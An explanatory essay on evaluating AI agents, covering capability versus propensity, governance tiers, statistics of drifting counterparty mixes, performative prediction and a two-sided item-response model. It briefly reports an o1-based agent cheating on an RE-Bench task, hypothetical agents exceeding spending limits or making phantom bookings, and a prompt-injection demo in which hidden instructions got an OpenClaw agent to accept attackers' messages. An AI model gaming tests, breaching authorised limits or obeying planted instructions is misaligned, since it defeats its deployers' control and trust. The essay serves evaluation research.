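# Capability and propensity in evaluating AI agents, from closed systems to open environments

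## Capability, propensity and three kinds of deployment

An evaluation of an AI agent is a test that gathers evidence about some property of the agent, usually to help an organisation decide whether and how to deploy it. Evaluators distinguish between an agent's capability, which is what it can do, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do.

A company might use an agent to buy server hardware, with a limit of $10,000 per order that appears only in the agent's written instructions. The payment account would also clear an order for $15,000, so the agent is able to overspend. If it does so in four of 1,000 ordinary orders, someone could not learn that rate by inspecting the account. Anyone who watched only 200 orders, all within the limit, might wrongly conclude that the agent was unable to exceed it.

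A large language model takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model placed in a software loop, in which it plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. The surrounding software is the scaffold, which supplies the tools and memory, runs the loop, and turns the model's text into real actions, such as a payment. (Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" only for the tools and memory and call the part that runs the loop the "harness"; many writers use one word for both.) The counterparty is the person or system on the other side of an interaction. For the purchasing agent, that may be a supplier's sales clerk or, increasingly, a supplier's own agent.

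In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) take their account of capability from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. On this account, a model has the capability to do something if it would usually succeed if it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. A model can therefore have a capability it never uses. For example, it may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. Trying need not imply anything about an inner life. The purchasing agent tries to overspend, in this sense, when it submits an order above the limit. Because the model must usually succeed, a single oversized order that slips through during a banking fault does not establish a capability.

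Because of the clause about background conditions, a claim about capability has to name the system and its circumstances. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same philosophers to list what to record: the system's name and version, whether anyone has trained it further for a special purpose, its settings, its tools, and how much computation it may use on the task. If the company takes away the payment account, the same model can no longer overspend, because that capability depended on both the model and the account.

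Propensity is the probability that an agent will behave in a given way under stated conditions. It is written as P(b | c), where b is the behaviour and c is the set of tasks, tools, instructions, counterparties and surroundings that the agent meets. A propensity cannot be reported without c, because rates change with conditions. For example, a rate of four in a thousand may be right for orders from familiar suppliers but wrong for orders from a supplier whose agent presses for a bigger sale.

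The definition covers what an agent does, whatever its motive. Reid and colleagues describe an invented procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Its negotiation with a seller's agent lasts for days, and partway through, the buyer corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. Nothing in the example suggests a motive to overspend, but an evaluator counting breaches would have to include this one. Testing the agent only in five-minute negotiations would not have revealed the breach.

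Where an act can be attempted and fail, the two properties multiply:

P(overspends | c) = P(attempts it | c) × P(succeeds | attempts it, c)

The first factor on the right is a propensity, and the second is high when the agent has the capability. One agent might submit an oversized order in 20 of 1,000 purchases and have half of those blocked by the bank, while another submits 10 in 1,000 and has none blocked. The accounts department sees ten oversized payments from each. If the bank's check lapses, the first agent's oversized payments double to 20, while the second's stay at 10. The company could not have told from the observed losses alone which agent it had.

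All four combinations of ability and inclination can occur:

| | Inclined to overspend | Disinclined to overspend |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | The agent regularly submits oversized orders, and the account clears them. | The account would clear an oversized order, but the agent seldom submits one. |
| **Unable** | The agent submits oversized orders, and the account rejects them. | The agent seldom submits an oversized order, and the account would reject it. |

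The two cells in the bottom row look equally safe if we count only money lost, but they differ once the agent gets a new tool or a stronger model, because an inclination that had no effect before now has one. The purchasing agent described at the start belongs in the top-right cell. Only its propensity keeps the company's money safe, so the company needs to know how far that propensity holds when conditions change.

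### How the tests differ

To find out whether the purchasing agent can overspend, a tester tells it outright to order $15,000 of hardware, rewords the instruction if it refuses, allows more attempts, and may improve the scaffold or train the model further. This is called elicitation. If the agent repeatedly places the order, it has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because a more skilful tester might have got the order through.

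The same pressure would ruin a propensity test, which measures how often an agent overspends when nobody asks it to. An agent that overspends because someone told it to has shown that it follows instructions. The tester therefore gives it ordinary orders and instructions and counts how often it overspends. *Evaluated Properties*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, says that tests of dangerous capabilities give upper bounds on the risk, while propensity tests show which default behaviours might cause trouble. It adds that everyday capability tests, which don't seek an upper bound, often push the agent only as hard as users will in practice. A buyer might consult such a test before choosing a coding assistant.

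Counting how often an agent overspends also takes more trials than pushing it to see whether it can. If the agent's true rate of overspending is four in a thousand, and each order is independent of the others, there is about a two-in-three chance that 100 test orders will include no overspending. With 1,000 orders, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. A cautious company would want to run the larger test, and to repeat it whenever conditions changed enough to move the rate.

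A test needs to resemble deployment much more closely when it measures propensity than when it measures capability. A tester can show that an agent is able to overspend in a bare laboratory set-up with a made-up supplier, provided the model, the tools and the account are the real ones. But measuring how often it overspends there is informative only if the agent behaves as it would in deployment. Evaluators use the term "validity" for the degree to which a test's result predicts behaviour in deployment. To build a valid propensity test, the tester must know a good deal about the deployment, including who the counterparties will be.

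In practice, each property affects measurements of the other. In CeSIA's example, a model's answers can become more truthful because it reports what it knows more honestly, which is a change in propensity, or merely because it knows more. A good score on an honesty test may therefore be evidence about knowledge. Propensity may also explain a bad score on a capability test. In RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from the evaluation group METR, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated on a task instead of solving it, so that run could not show whether it had the skill.

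Evaluators could in principle avoid some of this confusion by examining the processes inside the model that produce its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young allow for such internal assessments of capability and propensity, but judge that practically all useful assessments are behavioural at present, because researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough. Evaluators therefore have to observe what agents do, and someone has to choose the conditions in which they are observed.

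### Three tiers of governance

How well an evaluator can choose those conditions depends on who controls the other agents in the system. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues published a framework that sorts deployments into three tiers on this basis. They wrote it for Gradient Institute, a research organisation commissioned by the Australian government. The tiers differ in the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

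Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and controls the whole system. Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company, has trialled such a system, in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. The operator has reason to trust each agent because it knows where the agent came from. If two agents interfere with each other, the operator can inspect and change both.

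Federated governance begins when several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which may come from a contract among the participants or from a platform's terms. Each organisation governs only its own agents. Among the real deployments that Reid and colleagues describe, Pactum's agents, which negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, are the closest to the purchasing agent. They are an imperfect example of agents meeting agents, because the suppliers are still represented by humans. Reid and colleagues call a version with agents on both sides a near-term extension of a working system.

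Open environments have no common authority. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets people run agents that check in to flights, work through customer-service systems and manage personal accounts on the open web. There is no register of acceptable counterparties to consult beforehand. Some participants may voluntarily adopt shared standards, such as those for proving an agent's identity, but nobody can compel the rest to do so. Reid and colleagues advise a deployer in this setting to treat every counterparty as untrusted, however cooperative it first appears.

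In the framework, an organisation enters a tier by deciding to operate there, whatever its agents are technically able to do. Reid and colleagues' own warning about customer service shows that entry is not always a decision. A company may build an agent for human customers and classify it under singular governance. Once a customer sends an agent to make the enquiry, the system includes a component that the company does not control, and the company may not notice.

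Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and report that by mid-2026 companies mainly used agents for internal work that staff could check, or for narrow external tasks with strict guardrails. Systems designed for agents to coordinate with one another were rare. Commercial use therefore provides little evidence about how agents behave with unknown counterparties, and much of the evidence has to come from experiments and public trials.

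### The claim about evaluation

Reid and colleagues conclude from the three tiers that the more uncertain a deployer is about operating conditions, the more evaluation has to fall back on capability. Under singular governance, the counterparties are the organisation's own agents, so it can simulate them in evaluations with full knowledge of their design. Under federated governance, the counterparties are opaque. The organisation can test against simulated ones, which may not behave like those in production, or join the other participants in testing their agents together in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no outside harm. In an open environment, the set of possible counterparties is unlimited and the surroundings keep changing. Because propensity depends on deployment conditions, it also shifts over time, and an evaluation based on past data can become outdated.

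They illustrate the drift elsewhere with a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers are competing there for scarce slots, and the counterparties have adapted their strategies. The earlier result may have been sound, but it was obtained under conditions that no longer hold.

If the company fell back on capability for the purchasing agent, it would stop estimating how often the agent would overspend among strangers and instead ask how much the agent could spend at worst. If that amount is too high, the company can set the account to reject anything above $10,000. This fits Reid and colleagues' advice that organisations wanting tight control in open environments should limit their agents' tools and actions so that no combination of them can do serious harm.

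Reid and colleagues make the claim about evaluation in one paragraph of their discussion chapter, without citing or reporting any experiment, and their long glossary defines neither capability nor propensity. The first step of their argument is also weaker than it sounds. Full knowledge of how a counterparty is built is a real advantage, but it doesn't tell evaluators how a group of such agents will behave. In their chapter on singular governance, Reid and colleagues say that even an organisation's own agents adapt to each other and to their shared environment, that testing them together can become prohibitively expensive, and that simplified simulations leave a wide gap between what evaluators test and what happens in deployment.

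The argument also holds only if an agent's propensity depends substantially on its counterparties. If the purchasing agent would overspend four times in a thousand regardless of the seller, an evaluator would not need to know anything about the sellers, and a rate measured in-house would also apply on the open web. Finding out whether rates are that steady requires experiments.

Capability can serve as a fallback only if it is more stable than propensity. But capability also depends on background conditions, and Reid and colleagues themselves warn that a running agent can acquire channels and tools that nobody assessed when it was designed. They describe a shift in emphasis towards capability, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think propensities will matter more as agents improve, because a lack of ability will prevent fewer dangerous behaviours.

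## Why a measured rate depends on deployment conditions

An agent's overall rate of some behaviour is an average over the counterparties it deals with. Sort the counterparties into types, and let w_c be the share of the agent's interactions that involve type c, and p_c the rate of the behaviour in those interactions. Then the overall propensity is

P = Σ w_c p_c

where the sum runs over all types and the shares add up to one. A tester who reports only P has folded the shares into the answer, and nobody can recover them from it.

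A hypothetical booking agent shows how much the overall rate depends on the share of dealings with each kind of counterpart. The agent reserves restaurant tables and is instructed not to hold two for the same user on the same evening. It breaks this rule in 0.1 per cent of dealings when a person answers for the restaurant. Some restaurants instead use aggressive agents that threaten to release a table unless the caller confirms within seconds. The booking agent breaks the rule in 4 per cent of its dealings with these agents, usually by taking a second table as a backup.

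| Dealings with people | Dealings with aggressive agents | Calculation | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 4% | 0.178% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 4% | 1.66% |

The second rate is more than nine times the first, although the agent has the same model, scaffold and instructions in both rows. Even in the first row, aggressive agents take part in only 2 per cent of the dealings but account for 45 per cent of the broken rules, so a tester who left them out as too unusual would have missed those violations.

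If the company had recorded the two rates separately, it could have calculated the second row from the new mix without running another test. Separate rates therefore stay useful for longer than an overall rate, but only if the counterparties within each type are alike. For example, "aggressive agents" might cover two equally used programs, one that provokes a breach in 1 per cent of dealings and another in 7 per cent, for an average of 4 per cent. If restaurants switched to the second program, that average would rise, but the share of aggressive agents in the company's records would stay the same. Finer types would reveal the change, but each type would need its own trials.

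The formula also works with tasks, tools or instructions in place of counterparties. The mix matters more when the rates are further apart. In the booking example they differ by 3.9 percentage points, so shifting 10 percentage points of the mix from people to aggressive agents adds 0.39 points to the overall rate.

### Counterparties of unknown type

Now let a share u of the booking agent's counterparties be of no type that the company has tested. The known types contribute (1 − u)p to the overall rate, where p is the rate measured on them. The agent might break the rule in none of the remaining dealings or in all of them, so

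(1 − u)p ≤ P ≤ (1 − u)p + u

With p at 0.178 per cent and u at 40 per cent, the overall rate lies between 0.107 and 40.1 per cent. The measurements cannot exclude a rate near 40 per cent, although it is unlikely, and any narrower range requires an assumption about unknown counterparties. To guarantee a rate below 1 per cent from the measurements alone, the company would have to limit unknown counterparties to about 0.8 per cent of dealings.

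A limit on capability shrinks the range. An agent that attempted a breach in every dealing would breach only as often as its attempts succeeded, so its success rate, k, is the most its breach rate could be with any counterparty. Testers might instruct the agent to hold two tables and find that it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, because the booking platform rejects most duplicates. The top of the range would fall to (1 − u)p + uk, or 2.1 per cent, and the company could guarantee a rate below 1 per cent with up to 17 per cent of its counterparties unknown.

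This works if elicitation found the true ceiling, which is hard to establish, and if counterparties cannot raise it. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers at Zenity Labs planted hidden instructions that led an OpenClaw agent to create a new chat integration. The agent then accepted messages from the attackers' bot over Telegram. If a restaurant's agent similarly steered the booking agent to a second platform that does not check for duplicates, it would raise the ceiling above 5 per cent.

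The company may not know u either. It could offer separate interfaces for people and agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that it cannot enforce the separation, because an agent can use the human interface without declaring itself. CAPTCHA-style tests, which ask visitors to prove they are human, have drawbacks, and capable agents increasingly pass them. Some of the dealings that the company records as being with people may therefore belong in the unknown share.

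### A mix that drifts

Even if a company has tested every type, the mix of types may change after the measurement. If at most 2 per cent of dealings shift between types each month, up to 12 per cent will have shifted after six months. In the worst case, all of those dealings move from types with which the agent never breaks the rule to types with which it always does, and the overall rate rises by 12 percentage points. A rate measured at 0.178 per cent six months ago could therefore be as high as 12.2 per cent today.

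Knowing the separate rates makes the limit much tighter. The overall rate can change by no more than the share that has moved multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest rates. For the booking agent, that is 12 per cent of 3.9 points, or about 0.47 points, so the overall rate would rise to at most 0.65 per cent. To keep its figure within 0.1 points of the true rate, a company would have to remeasure the mix about every five and a half weeks.

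The 2-point limit needs a justification, which is hard to find in an open environment. A company's logs show how fast its mix has changed so far, but a popular new release of restaurant software could change it faster. The limit also covers only the shares in the mix. If the makers of the aggressive agents improve their tactics and the rate with those agents rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the overall rate rises from 1.66 to 2.46 per cent even if the mix stays at 60/40.

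Reid and colleagues suggest two ways to cope with drift. The first is to measure the agent against an internal baseline, which they say avoids the problem of stale tests because the point of comparison belongs to the deployer. A company might, for example, replay the same set of test dealings every month. In terms of the mixture formula, this holds the shares constant and tracks the agent's rates with the counterparties in the set. It would catch a model update that made the agent careless with people, but it would have kept returning 0.178 per cent while the real mix moved to 60/40. Their second suggestion, to keep updating the simulated environment, can correct the shares as well, but only if the company can find out whom its agent is meeting.

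### How many clean trials a low rate needs

Companies that want to show that an agent's rate of serious failure is very low usually cite a long run of trials without one. If the trials are independent and the agent fails each with probability q, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A higher failure rate would produce a run that long without a failure less than one time in 20, so statisticians treat 3/n as an upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence.

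To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000. An agent that handles 1,000 dealings a week takes 30 weeks to reach 30,000, and at 2 points a month the mix could shift by nearly 14 points in that time. The limit of 1 in 10,000 would then apply to the average rate over the 30 weeks, but the company wants to know the current rate.

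Discarding the older weeks makes the evidence more current but leaves fewer trials, and this trade-off can be calculated. If the agent's rates with any two types differ by at most 4 percentage points, drift in the mix moves the overall rate by at most 0.08 points a month. If the drift is always for the worse, today's rate exceeds the average over a period by up to half the maximum movement in that period.

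| Weeks of clean data | Limit on the average rate | Possible excess of today's rate over the average | Limit on today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.02 points | 0.17% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 0.06 points | 0.11% |
| 12 | 0.025% | 0.11 points | 0.14% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.28 points | 0.29% |

The tightest limit the company can support is roughly 1 in 1,000, using about six weeks of data. That is ten times looser than the target, and waiting longer would loosen it further. Only more dealings per week, slower drift or a smaller gap between the rates would tighten it.

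Testers could also run all 30,000 trials in a day against simulated restaurants. That would leave no time for drift, but the measured rate would apply to the mix of restaurants the testers chose.

All of this assumes independent trials. Reid and colleagues warn that when many running agents share one specification, a single flaw repeats identically in all of them. Counterparties can also share a program. If the 30,000 clean dealings involved only 40 different booking programs, and the program determines whether the agent breaks the rule, the company has in effect sampled 40 cases and can say at best that no more than about 7 per cent of such programs would set off a breach. Counting accounts can also overstate the number of independent cases. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

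### When deployment changes the data

The booking agent's own behaviour may also affect the mix of agents it meets. Restaurants may be installing aggressive agents because booking agents keep holding tables that nobody uses.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of such feedback for models whose predictions can change the outcomes they forecast. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to existing data, deployment changes the data, and the model is probably no longer the best one for the new data.

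Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people act on the model with those parameters. The function D, which takes a model and returns a distribution, is the distribution map. In ordinary machine learning D(θ) is the same whatever θ is. If we carry the idea over to an agent, the mixture formula becomes

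P(θ) = Σ w_c(θ) p_c(θ)

An update to the agent changes its rates directly, and it may also change the shares as other people and systems react to it. A company that tests an update against last month's counterparties measures only the direct effect.

The number ε measures how strongly the data change in response to the model. The map D is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of sand, this would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it travels. When ε is small, similar models lead to similar data distributions.

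Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining, and each round can be written as

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

where the loss is a score for how badly the model does. An example from the paper, with numbers filled in here, shows this settling down. A model predicts whether a coin will land heads from a feature X that is either +1 or −1. The true chance of heads is ½ + 0.2X before anybody acts on a prediction, and the model's prediction is ½ + θX. Acting on the prediction adds 0.2θX to the true chance.

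1. Before deployment, the best model has θ = 0.2.
2. Deploying it raises the true coefficient of X to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the model now underestimates the effect.
3. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, and deploying that model moves the coefficient to 0.248.
4. The next rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, and the sequence closes in on 0.25.

At 0.25 the model best fits the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining always converges to a stable model. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ and so has a single lowest point. It must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. If ε is also less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance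 to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

Retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. A model retrained on ones learns to predict 1, which produces zeros, and retraining on those zeros teaches it to predict 0, which produces ones again, so the cycle never ends. A booking platform could create a similar jump in outcomes by switching on a strict check for duplicates once complaints pass a set number and switching it off when they fall.

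*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a large family of methods converges to performative stability with no condition on the map from model to data. These methods update the model as data arrive and, averaged over many rounds, do no worse than the best single model chosen with hindsight. In the flipping example no single model is stable, so convergence there has to mean something weaker than settling on one model.

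A stable model is not necessarily a good one. In the coin example, the model with the lowest loss on its own data has θ = 0.33, because a more extreme prediction pushes the coin towards one side and makes it easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved. The bigger problem for evaluating agents is that "stable" and "best" are both defined only by the loss. If the booking agent's loss counts missed reservations but ignores duplicates, retraining may settle on an agent that holds duplicate tables in 10 per cent of its dealings, and further retraining would not change that rate.

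### Several systems adapting at once

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper by Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to AI systems that interact. It opens with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system has done what its developers asked, but fully booked restaurants are half empty while hundreds of people cannot get a table.

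Trivedi and colleagues extend performative prediction in two ways. The earlier work considered single predictions, while they consider an agent that takes a sequence of actions, so what it does early in a negotiation affects what it faces later. They also replace the single shifting distribution with several parties that respond, each with its own aims. They call the result endogenous non-stationarity, meaning that conditions change because other parties respond to the agent. They distinguish this from change with outside causes, such as the seasons. They define the train-test-deploy gap as the agent's performance on historical data minus its performance once others have adapted.

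Responses to a deployed AI system may come from people, from organisations that rewrite their rules, or from other algorithms. For instance, when car insurers set premiums by monitoring how customers drive, customers can start to drive differently, so the insurers' data no longer describe how people drove before. A company can update an AI system in days, but staff take weeks or months to learn new routines and legislators may take years to respond, so the effects of one deployment can still be emerging long after the next.

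Their boldest claim is that a change which improves an agent on past data can make it worse in deployment. They separate an update's direct effect, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, from its indirect effect through other people's responses. For example, an update might secure three more tables per hundred requests if restaurants didn't change their behaviour. If they respond by overbooking, and the agent loses five tables per hundred as a result, the update produces a net loss of two in deployment, while a test on last month's restaurants would show a gain of three.

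Trivedi and colleagues prove that such a reversal occurs if the others respond in their own best interest, their responses harm the deployer, and the responses are large enough. The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof shows that reversals can happen but not how often they do, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. Counterparties may also adapt in ways that help. For example, if a restaurant published its free tables in real time, the agent would have less reason to hold two. The proof concerns performance, so it doesn't directly address how often an agent breaks rules. A rate of rule-breaking can be split the same way, but someone would have to measure both parts.

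The paper's conclusion that test performance does not predict deployment performance under these conditions is too strong as a general statement. If the data change only slightly in response to the agent, a test on last month's counterparties is still a good approximation, and the 2020 theorem describes a case in which ordinary retraining is enough to handle the feedback. Trivedi and colleagues accept that the gap between test and deployment performance may stay within bounds for weakly capable systems, but they expect it to widen as systems become more capable, because others then have more to gain by adapting.

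Trivedi and colleagues' proposal for testing follows from the definition. An evaluation is static if its test conditions are fixed independently of the agent, even if it includes many scenarios, such as a booking test with 500 scripted restaurants. In a dynamic evaluation, the counterparties change their behaviour in response to the agent, as when five restaurants revise their tactics after each round. The score then describes the agent and its counterparties together. The simulated restaurants would have to adapt as real ones do, and Trivedi and colleagues say that no existing approach meets all their requirements.

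When several parties adapt to one another, they can also settle into any of several stable patterns. Restaurants and booking agents might arrive at honest bookings and no overbooking, or at phantom bookings and routine overbooking. In either case, no party would gain by changing course alone. According to Trivedi and colleagues, details such as the timing and scale of a deployment may decide which pattern emerges. Two cities could have the same agents and restaurants but different rates of rule-breaking, so an evaluator who assumed that the rate measured in one city applied to the other would be wrong.

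### Where the theorem fails for language-model agents

Evaluators would like a guarantee that an agent and its surroundings will stabilize, and the 2020 theorem provides one under certain assumptions. Language-model agents violate several of these assumptions, and some violations are easier to fix than others.

The sensitivity condition compares models by the distance between their parameters. Other parties never see an agent's parameters and react only to what it does, and two neural networks with very different parameters can behave identically. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore redefines the distribution map in terms of a network's predictions. The definition needs a further change for agents, because their behaviour also depends on their scaffold and instructions. If a company adds the line "secure a table at any cost" to its agent's instructions, the agent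 may treat restaurants very differently even though its parameters are unchanged.

Strong convexity also fails, because the loss of a large neural network, as a function of its parameters, has many low points. Retraining on the same data can therefore produce different models. The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the best model for the latest data in every round. Perdomo and colleagues relax this to one small improvement step per round, but they keep the convexity condition and need a stricter limit on ε. Many companies that deploy agents don't retrain them. They rent a model from a developer and adjust the instructions, and the developer updates the model for reasons that may be unrelated to table bookings.

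The amount of data needed is another obstacle. When the developer works from samples, the number sufficient for the theorem's guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features in each case. Ignoring constants, if that number is 1,000 with three features, it is 10 billion with ten for the same precision. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but a credit application has perhaps a few dozen features, and a negotiation in free text has no short list of features.

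The hardest assumption to repair is that the distribution map stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. This is plausible for a bank whose applicants react to its lending rules in much the same way each year, but it fails for a booking agent whose counterparties run on models that other companies update every few months. An agent unchanged since March could still meet different behaviour in September. If the companies that supply the restaurants' models are also retraining them against the booking agent, the data each side sees depend on the other's latest version. A company whose rate rises after it updates its agent cannot tell from its own records whether its update or a supplier's caused the rise.

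## Measuring propensity as a trait of a model

In the arithmetic of drift, an agent's rate with each kind of counterparty is a separate number that someone has to measure and later remeasure. Much of that work would be unnecessary if all the rates followed from one lasting trait of the underlying model. A company could measure the trait once, describe a new situation, and calculate how its agent would behave there. If restaurants switched to more aggressive booking software, the company would have to describe the new software but could keep the old measurement of its agent.

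Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a philosophical basis for this hope. They argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, stable features of a system that concern what it would do in different circumstances. A wine glass, for example, is just as fragile in a cupboard as on the edge of a table, although it is much more likely to break on the table. An agent's rate of rule-breaking could likewise vary between counterparties while the trait behind it stayed the same.

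Whether language models have such traits is an empirical question. To use one, an evaluator also needs a formula that takes the trait and a description of the situation and returns a probability.

### Why the usual model of ability does not fit

Psychologists have had a formula of this kind for ability since the 1960s. It belongs to item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, and is known as the two-parameter logistic model:

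P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The test-taker's ability is θ, the difficulty of the question (the "item") is b, and the parameter a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, the success rate is 73 per cent when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95 per cent when it is three units above.

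θ describes only the test-taker and b only the item, so knowing both lets us predict how the test-taker will do on an item it has never attempted. A lasting propensity would have to allow the same kind of prediction.

But the curve always rises with ability, so it can't represent a tendency that causes failure when it is either too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model with too little risk aversion picks the 1 per cent chance of $500, and one with too much takes the certain $10.

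### A curve with two sides

In February 2026, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced the rising curve with one that rises and then falls. Each item has a demand interval, from b_l to b_u, which contains the levels of the trait that lead to success, defined as choosing the option that best serves the stated goal. On their risk scale, negative numbers stand for risk-seeking and positive numbers for risk aversion. The interval for the lottery question runs from −3 to 1. A model can be only slightly risk-averse and still succeed, but it can be strongly risk-seeking because a 1 per cent chance of $500 is such a poor bet.

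They build the hill in three steps.

1. **Multiply two logistic curves.** One curve rises around b_l and the other falls around b_u, which gives σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)). The product is small if either factor is small, so a model can fail by having too little of the trait or too much. For the lottery question with a = 1, however, the product reaches only 0.78 at the midpoint of −1. For an interval from 0 to 1 it would reach only 0.39.
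2. **Steepen the sides of narrow intervals.** The slope a becomes a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the interval's width. The lottery question has r = 2, so a′ is about 1.65. For an interval one unit wide a′ would be 7.39, and for one ten units wide it would be 1.22, close to the original slope.
3. **Set the peak to 1.** Dividing by σ(a′r)², which is the product's value at the midpoint, makes success certain there. For the lottery question the divisor is about 0.93.

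The complete formula is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

and for the lottery question it gives these values:

| Trait level θ | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Another of the paper's examples, in which a model has to choose the pot with more money, shows the reason for the last two steps. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a fairly strong preference for red and still choose correctly. The interval is narrower in the first case, but a model with no preference should choose correctly every time in both cases, so a narrow interval must not lower the peak.

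The adjustments also keep the chance of success at either end of the interval close to one half. This matches the ability model, where difficulty is the level of ability that gives a one-half chance of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that when a = 1, the chance at either end stays between 0.50 and 0.57, however wide the interval is.

The ability model is a special case of the propensity model. If too much of the trait never does harm, b_u goes to infinity. The falling curve then equals 1 everywhere, a′ becomes a, the divisor becomes 1, and only σ(a(θ − b_l)) is left. Evaluators can therefore model both capability and propensity with one family of formulas.

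To estimate θ for a real model, they give it many items and use maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Suppose a model gets the lottery question right but fails a mirror-image question whose interval runs from −1 to 3. If θ were −1, the model would be certain to get the lottery question right and would have a 46 per cent chance of failing the other, so the probability of both results would be 0.46. If θ were −2, those chances would be 90 and 83 per cent, and the probability of both results would be 0.74. This is very close to the maximum, so the estimate is about −2. In a simulation with a true value of −1.5, maximum likelihood gave −1.51, while a cruder method, which averages the results of all the intervals containing each point, gave −1.09.

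### Twelve models and four tendencies

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on twelve language models from six families. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the other ten were open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They measured risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. For each trait they wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions, 1,412 in all, and kept them easy so that a lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer. One question is which of three cars is the most efficient, a red one that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 or a yellow one that gets 21.2.

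Another language model, GPT-4.1, set the intervals using a rubric that describes seven levels of the trait, from −3 to +3. Working outwards from 0, it judged at each level whether a model with that much bias would still choose the unbiased option more often than not. The last level at which the answer was yes became the end of the interval. This does not quite match the formula, because the 50 per cent point then falls somewhere between that level and the next, while the formula puts it exactly at the end of the interval.

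To create models with known tendencies, the researchers wrote seven system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the questions) for each trait. The prompt for level +2 of risk aversion told the model to prefer the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. They also ran every model without a prompt. These are some of the resulting estimates of θ for risk aversion:

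| Instructed level | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.13 | −2.16 | −1.35 |
| −2 | −1.90 | −1.94 | 3.64 |
| −1 | −0.04 | −0.34 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0.02 | −1.34 | −0.01 |
| +1 | 0.77 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| +2 | 2.09 | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| +3 | 2.22 | 2.37 | 3.63 |
| No prompt | 0.78 | −1.34 | 0.83 |

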